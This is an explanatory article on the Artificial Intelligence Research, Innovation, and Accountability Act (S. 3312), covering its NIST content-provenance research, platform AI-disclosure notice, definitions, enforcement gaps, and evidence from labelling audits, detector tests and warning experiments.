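# Content provenance, AI disclosure and the role of NIST in the Thune-Klobuchar AI bill

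## What is the Thune-Klobuchar AI bill, and what happened to it?

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) was a bill in the 118th United States Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). Its lead sponsors were John Thune, a Republican senator from South Dakota, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota. The bill would have created new legal duties for companies that run AI systems, and the Secretary of Commerce would have enforced them. It would also have assigned research into where online content comes from to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards and is not mainly a regulator. According to Inside Global Tech's *Bipartisan group of senators introduce new AI transparency legislation* (2023), the bill appeared to be one of the first with specific text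 regulating the testing and use of AI across industries.

The bill had two titles. Title I, on research and innovation, would have had NIST work on content provenance and on detecting AI-generated media. It would also have amended the rules on open government data and ordered a study of what keeps federal agencies from using AI. Title II, on accountability, defined terms and would have required platforms that use generative AI to make content users see to notify those users. It also covered riskier systems, enforcement and consumer education.

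Title II had two risk tiers. High-impact systems are those companies use for decisions on access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance, where the risk is significant. Their deployers would have had to send the Secretary a transparency report before deployment and every year after. Critical-impact systems are those used for biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice, where the risk is also significant. Their deployers would have had to file risk assessments and certify to the Secretary that the systems met federal testing standards. This was self-certification by the company, which the Secretary could have investigated later.

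### The sponsors' reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate floor speech on November 28, 2023, Thune (2023) held up American internet policy as the model for AI. He argued that the internet industry grew so fast largely because the government had not weighed it down with regulation, and that AI deserved a similarly "light touch". He also cited security, warning that falling behind China in AI could put the country at a serious disadvantage.

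Thune spent much of the speech arguing against two alternatives to the bill. He called the European Union's approach heavy-handed, and he thought President Biden's executive order on AI was far too broad, reaching even the algorithms that recommend films. He added that a new administration could easily reverse an executive order, and that this uncertainty would hold companies back. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

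Thune's argument for labelling was that people have trouble telling AI-made content from human-made content. He said this may not matter much for an amusing meme, but it does when a consumer wants to know whether an image is real. He therefore wanted transparency about content that AI had wholly or partly produced.

The bill's two tiers depend on a system's purpose rather than the kind of model it contains. A fairly simple machine-learning model that scores loan applicants could fall into the high-impact tier if the risk was great enough. This fits poorly with Thune's speech, which described the tiers as a narrow response to the recent leap in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT.

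Klobuchar gave her reasons for the bill in the press release on the day of introduction, the Office of Sen. John Thune's *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023). She said that AI brings serious risks along with its benefits and that "our laws need to keep up". The bill would put safeguards on the riskiest uses, such as those in critical infrastructure, and improve transparency for policymakers and consumers. The two senators agreed on a text but hoped for rather different things from it. Thune promised in the same release to "limit government intervention", while Klobuchar made no such promise and called the bill one step of many.

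### From introduction to expiry

Thune and Klobuchar introduced the bill on November 15, 2023, with Republicans Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito and Democrats John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján. All six sat on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which received the bill. Democrat Tammy Baldwin and Republican Cynthia Lummis joined later, making four sponsors from each party.

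On July 31, 2024, the committee approved the bill with an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaced the whole text. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), contains both the text filed in 2023 (the introduced version) and the committee's substitute (the reported version). The July 31 press release, the Office of Sen. John Thune's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), is a poor guide to the substitute because it repeats the outline from the 2023 release, including a five-year plan for certification, while the substitute has a three-year plan. In the release, Thune also urged Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to prioritise AI transparency legislation and bring the bill to the floor for a vote.

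The full Senate never voted on the bill. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, did not report it to the Senate until December 18, 2024, and it expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. According to the list of actions in Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, Cantwell reported the bill without a written report, the document in which a committee normally explains a bill section by section. As a result, there is little beyond the two texts of the bill to explain why the committee changed a definition.

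### The bill since 2025

Thune became Senate majority leader that same month, giving him control over which bills reach the floor. In *ARI Applauds Thune Election as Senate Majority Leader*, MacKenzie quoted Satya Thallam of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who expected "big developments in AI policymaking next year".

Nearly two years later, on September 23, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported that Thune and Klobuchar had yet to reintroduce the bill. Klobuchar was trying to win over more Democrats first, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware. A week earlier, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) had reported that Thune was working with Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Commerce Committee, and hoped to reintroduce the bill soon.

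The bill they plan to reintroduce seems to be largely different from S. 3312. Kight and colleagues describe a bill that would make companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. S. 3312 had no category for frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account that the draft would let the government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe and let a company challenge the decision in court. Under S. 3312, by contrast, the Secretary could ban deployment to punish an intentional violation, but could not keep a critical-impact system from the public because of what its risk assessment contained.

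Thune told Kight that two disagreements were holding up Democratic support. The first was over testing before release, which Democrats wanted to be mandatory but the draft made optional. Klobuchar said in a statement reported by Stan that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The second was that Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted Commerce to have the power to make rules on AI, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power. Yet S. 3312 had directed the Commerce Secretary to issue binding testing standards after public comment, so either Cantwell wants something much broader or Thune has grown warier since 2023. Cantwell has also released a separate framework on catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

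Labels on AI content have dropped out of this discussion. Thune's remarks in September 2026 covered "guardrails", advanced threats and the race with China, but not labelling or provenance. As of mid-September the negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether the provenance research and the platform notice would remain in the bill. Klobuchar has pursued disclosure in a separate bill. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, which she and Capito introduced in December 2025. It would require callers and text message senders to disclose when they use AI to emulate a human.

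### Provenance, watermarks, classifiers and disclosure

The content sections of S. 3312 depend on four ideas that are easy to confuse. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. A reader downloads it, uses an AI tool to add a capsized bus, and posts the result on a social network, where thousands of people share it.

Provenance information is a record of where a piece of digital content came from and how it was changed. A camera can write this record into a photo file and sign it cryptographically, which makes later tampering detectable. If a newspaper then crops the photo, its editing software can add a signed entry. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for these records. The 2023 press release from Sen. John Thune's office compared the proposed NIST research to the coalition's efforts. A provenance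 record may omit parts of a file's history, and it does not show whether the photographer staged the scene. A screenshot of the photo also loses the original record. A missing record does not prove that a picture is fake, because most pictures never had one.

A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself and meant to be hard to remove. If the AI tool puts a faint pattern into the pixels it produces, the pattern may well survive the screenshot that destroyed the record. Someone with the right detector could then learn that the tool helped make the picture. But watermarking works only for tools whose makers choose to use it, and a determined person can often damage a watermark.

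A classifier is a trained model that examines a piece of content and estimates whether AI made it. It works even if nobody attached anything to the picture, but its estimates are sometimes wrong. The flood picture is a hard case because most of it came from a camera. A classifier might pass the whole image as genuine, or flag it without showing that only the bus is false.

Disclosure is what the viewer learns about the picture. The social network might put a label beside it, hide the details behind a menu or show nothing, whatever information it has about the file. A label is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, which may be a signed record, a watermark, a classifier's estimate or just the word of the person who posted the picture.

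The altered photograph came from a newspaper's camera and AI made part of it, but the people sharing it may not know either fact. To help them, detection results would have to be shown by the platform, and any prominent label would have to be correct. None of this quite answers Thune's question of whether the image is real, because an unaltered photograph of a flood ten years ago would pass every test even if someone posted it as today's news.

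S. 3312 assigned all four ideas to NIST as subjects for research. It required platforms to disclose only their own use of generative AI, through the platform notice. They would not have had to tell users that a particular picture had been altered.

### Who defines the terms

Section 201 of the bill defines the main terms, "AI system", "generative", "high-impact", "critical-impact", "developer" and "deployer", and neither Commerce nor NIST could have changed those definitions. The reported version delegates only one part of them, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine which infrastructure counts as critical.

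This arrangement gives companies some certainty, since only a new law can change the boundary, but it also makes mistakes slow to fix. That could be a problem, because the committee rewrote all six definitions less than nine months after the senators introduced the bill.

| Term | Introduced version | Reported version |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | An engineered system that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives", with varying adaptability and autonomy | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for "explicit and implicit objectives" |
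| Generative AI system | Generates "novel data or content" in written, audio or visual form | Generates "output, such as data or content" in those forms |
| High-impact system | Developed for the purpose of making decisions with a significant effect on access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance | Deployed to make decisions on such access, or largely to replace human discretion; adds government services |
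| Critical-impact system | Makes decisions with a significant effect on biometric identification without consent, critical or space-based infrastructure, or criminal justice | Also covers systems that facilitate human decisions; drops space-based infrastructure and limits critical infrastructure to six kinds |
| Deployer | Uses or operates a system | Also anyone who substantially modifies a system or trains it on new data |
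| Developer | Designs, codes, produces or owns a system as a baseline model, and does not deploy it | The same, with the word "initially" added |

The new definition of an AI system closely follows the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in November 2023. Its key word is "infers", which means that the system works out from its input what to produce. A lawyer could have argued that the introduced version covered some ordinary software, since programs that apply fixed rules also produce outputs for human-defined objectives. Such software fits much less easily under the new definition. Dropping "human-defined" broadens the definition to cover trained models, which may pursue aims that nobody wrote down.

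Under the introduced version's definition of "generative", a company could have argued that a retouched photograph is not "novel" content. The committee's reported version rules out that argument, but read literally, its definition covers almost any AI system, even a spam filter. Every AI system, as the bill defines it, generates output of some sort, and the outputs listed after "such as" are only examples. In practice, the platform notice was narrower, because it applied only where a platform used such a system to generate content that the user sees.

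A less visible change, to the definition of "significant risk", may have mattered more for the two tiers, which both depend on that term. In the introduced version, it meant a risk of harm that was severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-lasting all at once, a test few systems would have met. In the reported version, any one kind of grave harm is enough, as is a high probability of substantial harm. The committee also narrowed the part on rights, so that a system had to violate constitutional rights rather than only put them at significant risk.

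The distinction between developer and deployer remained inconsistent. The definition of a developer excluded the deployer of the same system, yet a new section 209 applied both sets of duties to any company that was both. The drafters presumably meant to cover firms that build and run the same model, but under a strict reading of the definition those firms are only deployers.

Section 102, on provenance research, does not define "provenance" or "watermarking", so the bill leaves their meaning to NIST. The section mentions watermarking twice, once as a way to attach a statement of origin and once as a way to verify one. It does explain classifiers, which it describes as trained models that distinguish AI-generated content.

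## What would NIST have had to do?

Section 102 of the bill gave NIST four tasks: research on ways to record where content comes from (its provenance), technical help for standards bodies, a pilot at one or two federal agencies, and a report to Congress. It gave NIST no power over companies, so NIST could not have made a camera maker, an AI company or a social network use these methods.

### The four tasks

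NIST would have had 180 days from enactment to begin the research. Under the reported version of the Senate bill, the research had to cover ways to attach a statement of origin to human-made content, to verify such statements and to show users clear labels. It also had to cover the necessary technology and infrastructure, ways to keep the burden on content producers small, and the use of provenance tools to credit human creators. NIST could have added related subjects.

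The research was supposed to cover both AI-generated content and human work, but the item in this list on attaching statements mentions only human content. No item covers how an AI company should mark its systems' output, though NIST could have added that subject.

Once NIST's director judged a method ready for standardisation, NIST would have had to offer technical review and assistance to whichever federal agencies and nongovernmental standards organisations the director chose. Those bodies would have written the standards. The committee changed this part's heading from "Development of Standards" in the introduced version to "Technical Assistance on the Development of Standards". The new heading fits the provision better, since neither version let NIST issue a standard itself.

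For the pilot, NIST would have picked at most two agencies and tested ways to authenticate the origin of government content and any changes to it. The public would have received real files containing provenance data. A weather agency, for instance, could have signed its storm maps so that anyone could check whether a map on social media was the original. The reported version extended the pilot to content that contractors make for the government. NIST would have briefed two congressional committees every year until the pilot ended, ten years after enactment. That is a long time for a trial at two agencies, and the text has no mechanism for extending a successful method to the rest of the government.

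The report to Congress was due within a year of enactment. It had to describe the progress of standardisation and recommend action to "encourage or require" widespread adoption. Adoption could therefore have become mandatory, but only if Congress or a regulator acted on NIST's advice. If NIST had taken the full 180 days it was allowed to start its research, it would have had about six months of that research to draw on, so the first report would probably have mostly covered other people's work.

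The reported version authorised no money for any of this. It placed the research inside an existing AI programme under section 22A of the NIST Act. According to the U.S. Code, that programme's authorisation rose from $64 million for fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million for fiscal year 2025, the last year covered. If the bill had become law in December 2024, about nine months of authorised funding would have remained. Congress can fund an agency without a current authorisation, but the provenance work would have had to compete for money with everything else NIST does.

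Nobody seems to have published an official figure for the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) did not estimate spending that would depend on later appropriations. In *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation*, Langevin (2024) counted new activities for NIST in seven of ten AI bills that the committee had recently debated, and asked whether the agency had the resources for them all.

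### "Mandatory" methods and "guidelines"

The committee changed two phrases in section 102 that could have mattered a good deal, and it explained neither.

The bill text the U.S. Senate published in November 2023 called for research on "secure and binding methods" for human authors to attach statements of provenance. "Binding" here has the same technical meaning as in C2PA's standard, which is tying a statement to one particular file so that nobody can move it to another undetected. The reported version changes the phrase to "secure and mandatory methods", which loses the technical meaning and suggests an obligation without identifying who would have it.

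The phrase could mean that NIST should study tools that attach a record automatically and do not let the author switch it off. It could also mean that NIST should study how a legal mandate might work, which would fit the report's advice on whether to require adoption. Or it may be a mistake by a drafter who took "binding" in its legal sense. The rest of the phrase supports this explanation, since it refers to methods "for human content to append statements", although content cannot append statements to itself. On any reading, section 102 would have put no duty on authors. But research into compulsory marking of human work could have worried photographers who need to stay anonymous, and it fits badly with the item on keeping burdens small.

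The committee changed the pilot's "open standards" to "guidelines". An open standard is a published specification that any company can build to, so that one firm's software can read a file that another firm's camera signed. Guidelines are advice and need not contain a specification. The committee may have wanted to keep NIST from writing a rival to C2PA's standard, or just to give NIST an easier job. The change also removed the section's only reference to openness, so NIST could have run the whole pilot on one vendor's proprietary system.

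### Detection under section 103

Section 103 would have added two subjects to the list of AI research in section 22A. One was best practices for detecting AI output, including text, audio, images and video. The other was anomalous behaviour by AI systems, which NIST was to "detect and understand" under the introduced version and "detect and mitigate" under the reported version.

Section 103, titled "Standards for detection", would not have required NIST to produce any standards. Under section 22A, the director "may" support research, best practices and voluntary standards, which "may include" the listed subjects. The list already ends with any other area the director considers critical to trustworthy AI, so NIST could study detection without the amendment. Section 103 would have shown that Congress cared about the subject, which might have helped NIST defend a budget request.

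### Guidance for other agencies

Sections 204 and 205 cover high-impact systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than online content. The committee strengthened NIST's position most in these sections.

Under the introduced version, NIST would have had a year to write recommendations for individual agencies on overseeing these systems in their sectors. Each agency head would then have had 90 days to reply in writing. The agency could adopt all or part of a recommendation or refuse it, but it would have had to give reasons for whatever it refused and a timetable for carrying out the rest. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies, would have published the recommendations and replies, collected yearly progress reports and told Congress if an agency failed to send one. This procedure closely resembles that of the National Transportation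 Safety Board, which investigates accidents and sends the Transportation Department recommendations that the department may decline.

In 2023, the Office of Sen. John Thune described this as giving OMB the job of "interagency implementation". That overstated OMB's role, because OMB could not have overruled a refusal.

The reported version removed the right to refuse. NIST would have written general guidelines within a year, and each agency would have had another year to draw up an oversight plan for its sector, under an instruction that it "shall follow" NIST's guidelines. The bill named 14 departments, from Agriculture to Veterans Affairs, and let the Secretary add more. The list omitted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although credit and jobs are two of the main uses that make a system high-impact.

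NIST's guidelines would have bound agencies only when they wrote their plans. Section 204 neither required agencies to turn those plans into regulations nor gave them new authority over private companies. The committee also dropped the requirement that OMB publish the documents, which might have made the process harder for the public to follow.

The drafting is poor in places. Section 205 defines an "agency oversight plan" as a guideline that NIST develops under section 204. Read literally, that definition would have made agencies report on NIST's document instead of their own. The Congressional Budget Office took the plans to be the agencies' own, which is surely what the committee meant. Another clause requires agencies to update "sector-specific recommendations" that are no longer in the reported version.

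### How C2PA's signed records work

C2PA's standard, the sponsors' model for the research, gives some idea of what NIST might have helped to spread.

A camera's C2PA record contains statements about the picture, such as when it was taken and on what device. The camera also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image data, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. A certificate stored with the record identifies the signer, usually a company that makes the device or software rather than the person who took the picture.

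When editing software adds its own signed record, that record refers back to the camera's. A reader's software can recalculate the hash, check each signature against its certificate, and check whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. If somebody changes the image without updating the record, the hashes won't match.

AI companies can use the same system to sign what their tools produce. The record then includes a label showing that the content came from AI, taken from a vocabulary maintained by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

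The system makes a record hard to forge but does little to stop anyone from deleting it, which people can easily do by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* described a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button kept the C2PA record in the file, but an ordinary "Save as" in the browser saved the video without it.

Some content never receives a record, even when it comes from a company that supports the standard. OpenAI said that all Sora videos carry C2PA data, but the post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reports finding the data only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark. The author disclaims expertise in cryptography, and the results come from one person's downloads, but anyone with a C2PA checker could repeat the test.

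A genuine signature can also accompany a misleading picture. If someone photographs an AI image on a screen with a camera that signs its photos, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. NIST warned in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that technical checks can create a false sense of trust in a real picture shown out of context.

### Tests of uploading and labelling

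Most people see pictures and videos on social networks, so a provenance record is of little use to them if it disappears during the upload. The Washington Post tested this in 2025 by uploading an AI video with a provenance marker to eight major platforms. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the marker, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open. The test used a single clip, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight platforms removed the marker.

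Larger audits have instead measured how often platforms label AI content. Over three weeks in 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results, in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, varied widely:

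| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These figures do not measure how many records survived. A platform may delete a record after using it to label a post, or keep the record and show no label. It may also label a post because of a watermark or a classifier. The two audits used different sets of content, so comparing them cannot establish whether labelling improved.

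Part of the problem is that platforms look for different data. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains some of the March failures. Meta's AI tool wrote its notice into an ordinary photo metadata field, which Instagram recognised in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, yet Pinterest picked up only OpenAI's version. Technical assistance under section 102 could have helped with this sort of problem, since both sides already wanted to exchange the information but had implemented it differently. NIST could have done less about a platform that chose to discard the data.

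### Watermarks and classifiers as a backup

NIST suggested pairing signed metadata with a robust hidden watermark. The watermark would probably survive when content moved between platforms, and the metadata would give fuller information to anyone who still received it. Some watermarks can carry the metadata inside the content.

A little evidence suggests that this works when a company checks its own output. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, gave Google's Gemini chatbot images from Google's own generator after removing their visible watermarks. Gemini identified them as AI-generated in all five tests, probably by detecting an invisible watermark that remained. Five tests are very few, and none involved a determined attacker, who might use another AI model to redraw the image without the invisible watermark.

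In *Deepfakes 2026*, NIST cites a 45–50% fall in performance when detection classifiers move from academic tests to real use. One reason is that developers often test a detector on the kinds of fakes they trained it on, while real material comes from newer generators and has been compressed and edited. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detectors at thirteen companies, found them at six and fooled all but one. In June it had found that Pangram, a detector for AI-written text, often misclassified rhyming chatbot output.

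### What NIST has done without the law

NIST did much of the research on Thune and Klobuchar's list while the bill was still in committee. Its report, written under the Biden executive order, came out in November 2024, a month before Cantwell reported the bill to the Senate. It surveyed methods for attaching provenance data, verifying it, detecting AI content and showing the results to users. NIST concluded that no technique was a complete solution on its own. It also said that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most might be years from widespread use on mobile devices.

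Since then NIST has concentrated on testing. In a pilot study of AI-written text, some teams submitted systems that summarised articles, and others submitted detectors designed to distinguish those summaries from human-written ones. NIST received 48 valid generator submissions from 6 teams and 348 valid detector submissions from 11 teams, according to its workshop slides (NIST, 2025).

The study, which NIST published in June 2025, scored detectors in two ways. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score measures whether a detector's confidence is justified. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the detector's stated probability that a text is AI-written and y is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not, so lower is better. A detector that gives a human text a 90%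 chance of being AI-written scores 0.81 on that text, while one that gives it 10% scores 0.01. The distinction between AUC and the Brier score matters for labels because a detector can rank texts well and still be far too confident about a particular one.

In August 2025 NIST also issued guidelines on detecting face morphs, which are photos that blend two people's faces so that both can pass an identity check with the same picture. Biometric Update's *New NIST guidelines look at face morph attacks* describes the guidelines as a plain-language introduction for organisations that check identity photos.

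The testing has since expanded. As of October 2026, NIST listed a new text challenge and a challenge on embedding and detecting image watermarks as under way. Challenges for AI images and audio were still to come. For its deepfake benchmark, NIST starts with realistic faces that belong to no real person, swaps faces and bodies, changes the context, and deliberately alters images to fool detectors.

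A related project is for forensic examiners, who may have to defend a finding in court. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* sets out plans for guidelines and a practice kit with sample media and scoring tools. Examiners would learn to test detectors themselves on the kind of material they receive, such as low-quality surveillance footage and files that social networks have compressed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning the project into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. In August 2026, NIST was still preparing to ask examiners which tools they use.

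This work covers most of what section 103 called for on detecting AI output and much of the research in section 102. But none of these projects has federal agencies publish their own content with signed provenance records, as the pilot would have done, and none gives Congress NIST's advice on whether to require adoption.

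## What would platforms have had to tell their users?

Section 102 assigned research to NIST that might eventually have led to labels on individual pictures and videos. The platform notice required by section 202 would have done less but taken effect sooner, 180 days after enactment. In both versions of the bill, the notice covered only a platform's own use of generative AI, and the operator would not have had to label individual items.

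### What the notice required

The operator would have had to give the notice on the platform, in a "clear and conspicuous manner", before the user interacted with AI-made content. A line in the terms of service would hardly have met that test. But section 202 did not set the wording, size or position of the notice, or direct the Secretary to write rules about them. A banner reading "This service uses AI to create some of what you see" would probably have been enough.

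A platform could also have let users choose to see the notice only the first time they came across AI-made content. A user who chose this might never have seen the notice again, even after the platform moved from AI captions to AI videos. Other users would presumably have kept seeing it, though section 202 leaves open how often. A notice directly above every AI-written summary would have been close to a label on each one. Users who saw the notice only at login would have learned just that the site used AI somewhere, and most operators would probably have preferred to show it there.

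The introduced version required the operator to give notice before the user interacted with content from any generative AI system, which could have included a picture that another user had made elsewhere and uploaded. The committee fixed this ambiguity in the reported version by limiting the requirement to systems "used by the online platform".

### Which platforms had to give it

The two versions in the U.S. Senate's print covered quite different platforms. The introduced version covered almost any website or app open to American consumers, and listed social networks, video sharing services, search engines and content aggregators as examples. It exempted non-profit research platforms and small businesses, but a business counted as small only if it had no more than 500 employees, averaged less than $50 million a year in receipts, and handled the personal data of fewer than 1 million people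 a year. A company with 20 employees and hardly any revenue would still have had to give notice if its free app handled the personal data of 2 million users a year.

Most of this came from a bill on personalised feeds that Thune had promoted for years, as the Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency* (2019) shows. The U.S. Senate's *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021), a later version that never left committee, defines a "covered internet platform" in nearly the same words as S. 3312, with the same four examples and the same three limits. It makes it unlawful to operate a platform that selects content with an "opaque algorithm", meaning one that relies on personal data the user did not provide for that purpose, unless the operator notifies users and meets a further condition. The introduced version of S. 3312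 likewise banned platforms from using generative AI unless they gave notice. Klobuchar and Lummis also cosponsored the earlier bill, according to LegiScan's *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021).

The further condition, which was more useful to users, required platforms to offer a version without the opaque algorithm and an easy way to switch to it. S. 3312 borrowed the notice requirement but not this one, so a user who disliked AI-made content could have done little except leave the platform. It also moved enforcement from the Federal Trade Commission, which already polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to the Secretary of Commerce.

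The committee replaced the ban with a requirement that platforms give notice, although the subsection kept the heading "Prohibition". It also changed the definition of a platform. The reported version covers a site or app only if it "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content", such as a social network or a virtual reality environment. This wording is almost identical to a definition in the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act* (2024), which the Senate passed on July 30, 2024, the day before the committee approved S. 3312. AGORA's *Kids Online Safety Act, Title II (Filter Bubble Transparency)* (2024) shows that the filter bubble rules had already gone through the same change, so the committee may just have been keeping Thune's bills consistent.

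The borrowed definition suited the children's bill better than it suited S. 3312. The children's bill covered several kinds of service, including online platforms, video games, messaging apps and video streaming (Congressional Research Service, 2024). S. 3312 adopted only the online platform category, and its new definition dropped the old references to search engines and content aggregators without replacing them.

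The size limits disappeared with the old definition. A volunteer-run forum would have had to give notice if it used AI to summarise long threads, while a search engine with a billion users would not. The July 2024 release from the Office of Sen. John Thune still described the duty as one for "large internet platforms". That description was already imprecise for the introduced version, which covered some small companies, and it was wrong for the text the committee had just approved.

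Four cases show how much the change of definition mattered:

| Case | Introduced version | Reported version |
|---|---|---|
| A large search engine puts an AI summary above its results | Notice required | No notice, because a search engine is not mainly a forum for user content |
| A large company offers a standalone chatbot | Notice required | No notice, for the same reason |
| A large social network publishes posts written by its own AI | Notice required | Notice required, as it would be for a small network |
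| A user uploads a deepfake made with another company's tool | No notice about the deepfake | No notice about the deepfake |

The committee removed from the disclosure requirement two of the most common ways people read text written by a company's own AI. This matters little for chatbots, since their users generally know they are using AI. It matters more for search summaries, which appear above links to pages that people wrote, because a reader in a hurry may not notice where the AI's text ends.

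The altered photograph of the flooded street belongs in the last row of the table. If the person who added the capsized bus had used the social network's own image tool, the network would arguably have been generating content that its users see, and would have needed the general notice. A chatbot app with a public feed where people share the images they make is also hard to place under the reported version, because it would depend on whether the app's main purpose was the feed or the chatbot.

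### Enforcement and cost

If the Secretary learned through a complaint or an investigation that a platform was violating section 202, the Secretary had to notify the operator immediately and order it to fix the problem. If the operator did too little within 15 days, the Secretary could take enforcement action under section 208, but did not have to. A platform that had shown users no notice for a year could therefore have escaped any penalty by adding one within 15 days of being notified.

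The committee strengthened enforcement by giving the Secretary an express power to investigate, including after a report from a third party, but it left a gap in the penalties. Section 208 lets the Secretary fine critical-impact AI organisations, which are non-government bodies that deploy critical-impact systems, and deployers of high-impact systems, but it does not mention platforms. In the introduced version, the maximum fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever is greater. The reported version uses the value of the AI product behind the violation instead.

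On a strict reading, the Secretary could have ordered a social network to post the notice but could not have fined it for refusing. However, Section 208 allows fines on the listed companies for violating any part of the Act, so a network that used a high-impact system to screen its job applicants could have been fined for a missing notice, while a network that hired without such a system could not. When the committee revised the general list of those subject to enforcement, it added developers of critical-impact systems but still left platforms out.

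The contrary reading starts from section 202, which allows "enforcement action under section 208" against a platform operator that fails to comply. Those words would have almost no effect if section 208 did not cover platforms, and courts generally try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect. Section 208 also lets the Attorney General sue to collect a civil penalty after a finding of noncompliance "with this Act", without repeating the list. This reading is probably closer to what the sponsors wanted, since Thune's office said that Commerce would have authority to enforce the notice requirement. But a platform facing a large fine could still have reasonably argued that Congress had not clearly authorised the fine.

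Even on the contrary reading, some remedies were missing. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction only over section 207, which covers certification of critical-impact systems. The Secretary could ban deployment after an intentional violation only for systems in the two risk tiers. The size of a fine would also have been hard to predict. A free AI summary has no obvious transaction value, so the $300,000 limit would probably have applied under the introduced version. Under the reported version, twice the value of a large company's AI product could have been an enormous sum, and the text includes no method for valuing the product.

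The Congressional Budget Office counted the platform notice among the bill's mandates on private companies and expected the additional cost of complying to be small, though it gave no figure. That estimate is plausible, because an operator knows whether it runs a generative AI system and can add a banner without examining uploads. To label other people's deepfakes, it would have to find them first. The office could not estimate the cost of certifying critical-impact systems because the testing standards did not yet exist. It expected fines under the whole bill to bring in no more than $500,000 over ten years, which is less than two fines of $300,000.

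### Would the notice have changed what people believe?

Most experiments on AI disclosure attach a label to a particular article or video. A few test general warnings, which are more like the platform notice because they do not identify any item as AI-made.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 275 people in the United States. Participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others saw a deepfake. Beforehand they received no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. They then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty):

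| Warning | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The general warning made people rely less on both videos, but it did not significantly change whether they thought either one was fake. They seem to have become warier without getting better at telling real videos from fake ones. Each group had only about 40 people, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

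An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of the videos they were about to see was a deepfake. Only 21.6% flagged the deepfake alone, and nearly half flagged more than one video.

Both warnings were about forgery, which made them more alarming than anything section 202 required, such as a notice that a platform uses AI to write captions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a message closer in tone, in a mid-2024 survey of a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. All of them were shown a news article about universal basic income, and half first received a short text explaining that news media had started to use generative AI. On its own, the text had no significant effect on how accurate people found the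 article, their interest in the policy, their support for it or their concern about misinformation. This is probably the best available guide to how users would respond to the platform notice, and it suggests a very small effect. Participants also read the text only moments before the article, while a user who chose the first-time option might have seen the platform's notice months earlier.

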